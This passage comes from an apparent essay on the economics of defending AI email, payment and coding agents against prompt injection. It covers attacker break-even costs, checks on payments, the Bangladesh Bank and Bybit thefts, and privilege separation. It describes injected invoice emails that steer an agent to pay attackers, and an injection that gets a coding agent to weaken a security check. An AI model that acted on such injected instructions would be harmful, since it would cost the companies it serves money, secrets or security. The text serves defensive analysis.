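The table leaves out the cost of studying the victim and finding an account. Even so, if q is 0.2, an attacker who pays $1,300 for a working injection breaks even when about one in 14 ends in a payment. Raising the price of an injection tenfold would ruin the licence seller, but might not stop an attacker who expects $17,600.

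These prices understate the effect of hardening, because most searches against the SecPO model found nothing. A bulk attacker can drop the hard cases and use whatever works, but someone who wants one company's money has to beat the model that company uses, on a task its agent performs. If that task is among the hard ones, the attacker may spend the whole budget and get nothing.

A patient attacker can try again with other tasks or search for longer, which finds more attacks. But every email sent to the same company is another chance for someone to notice. This helps the defender more than it would on the open web, where an attacker can test different wordings on strangers.

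### Large payments are easier to check

Thieves who target a particular company will also leave it alone if robbing it costs more than they expect to keep. The last column of the table shows how much payment measures could still deter them. At q = 0.02, an injection that costs $1,300 has to succeed three times in four for the attacker to break even.

Banks are more likely to reach such a low q with large payments than with small ones. Phoning a supplier takes about as long for a $3 payment as for an $88,000 one, but only the larger payment justifies the call. Holding $88,000 for three days costs about $36 in interest at 5% a year. Few suppliers would mind waiting that long for a first payment, but a shopper would find the same wait absurd for a $3 purchase.

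A theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows that checks can stop most of an attack and still let a large sum through. In February 2016, hackers used the bank's own systems to order transfers of about $951 million from its account in New York. Banks blocked most of the transfers, but $101 million went out. Of that, $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a misspelled name. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. Limiting the thieves to less than 9% of what they tried to take would be a fine result against the licence seller, but here it still meant a loss of $81 million.

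A delay also has to lead to an independent check. In the invoice campaign, a controller who replied to the email to confirm the payment would have been writing to the attacker, and an agent that searched the mailbox for evidence would have found the fake email thread. The person checking has to use a telephone number or bank details from the company's earlier records.

Attackers can also ask for a payment that the company already expects. If they change the bank details on a supplier's genuine invoice, the amount and timing look normal, and only the account is new. A hold on first payments to new accounts would catch this, but a rule that checks only unusually large amounts would not.

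### State-backed theft

North Korea's hackers want money, so measures against cash-out ought to affect them. The largest thefts suggest that the effect is too small.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the screen showed a routine transaction while the staff signed a different one. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but that less than 4% was frozen.

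Sanctions had not closed the routes for laundering stolen funds. Before the United States sanctioned the mixer Blender, North Korean hackers used it to process more than $20 million of the roughly $620 million stolen from Ronin, a network built for an online game. This small share suggests that Blender was only one of several routes.

Sanctions may still impose high fees and long delays on the thieves. But if laundering left North Korea only a tenth of the money from Bybit, it would still have about $150 million. The hackers can also wait years to cash out, and their government protects them, while a criminal who rents an injection tool for $150 a month has neither advantage.

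Neither theft involved a web agent. But a company that let an agent sign large cryptocurrency transfers would attract the same thieves and could expect to recover little. It would do better to keep most of its funds in wallets that the agent can't use.

### Espionage and sabotage

A spy who reads a company's merger plans, or a saboteur who gets a coding agent to weaken a security check, receives no payment from the victim. There is therefore no account to freeze, and q has no meaning in the profit equation. The attacker's employer decides what the result is worth and sets the budget accordingly. Carlini and colleagues list espionage, disruption and ideology among the motives for attacks but leave these three out of their economic model.

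Espionage sometimes leaves financial evidence. Someone who steals merger plans can trade shares on them, and brokers might notice. But a rival bidder can use the stolen plans to make a better offer, and no bank will see anything suspicious.

Herley's argument about choosing targets still applies in part, because spies also have limited staff. They have no reason to read most people's email, whatever agents those people use. But if AI makes each victim much easier to study, a state could monitor many more people, such as every engineer at a supplier instead of a few executives.

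Raising the cost of access does little against an attacker with a government's budget. An extra dollar for an account, or an extra few hundred dollars for an injection, is trivial compared with one intelligence officer's salary. Hardening still makes each attempt less likely to work, but these attackers can afford many attempts and may need to succeed only once.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

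If an attacker can afford to beat the model and doesn't depend on a bank, the remaining protection is to limit what the agent can misuse. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* recommends separating privileges and having people confirm sensitive actions. Trent advises companies to have people, not the agent, release payments and change suppliers' bank details, and to remove invisible characters before a model reads an email.

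For invoices, separation could start with a model that reads incoming email and has no tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. A program without a language model compares the form with the company's records and rejects an invoice that matches no order. A payment agent then prepares the transfer, but can send it only to bank details that a person has already approved. An injection in the email could still put a false amount in the form, but it couldn't add a payee, because neither the form nor the payment agent provides a way to do so.

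Checking takes little staff time if people check only rare events. Suppose a company pays 200 invoices a month and five are from new suppliers. Five ten-minute calls take less than an hour. If the calls remove a one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of losing $88,000, they save $88 a month on average, more than many accounts clerks earn in an hour.

A coding agent can be allowed to work on a copy of the software and propose changes, but not release them. This stops it from damaging the live system, but a reviewer still has to recognise any backdoor in the proposed code, and agents can produce more code than people can read carefully. A company can ask for a second reviewer wherever the code handles passwords or payments.

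Confidential email is the hardest of the three to protect, because an assistant is useful mainly for the information it can access. The company can limit it to one project's messages at a time, and keep it from sending anything while it is reading mail from strangers. For the most sensitive material, such as merger plans, the safest choice is to deny the assistant access and have people do that work.

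These limits hold only if the attacker can't change them. At Bybit, several people approved the transfer, but they all relied on software the thieves had altered. A company needs to enforce its limits at the bank, or on a separate system that can't be opened with the agent's passwords, and to show the person approving a payment the details the bank will use. An intruder who has taken over the company's network could then do no more with the agent's account than the agent could.
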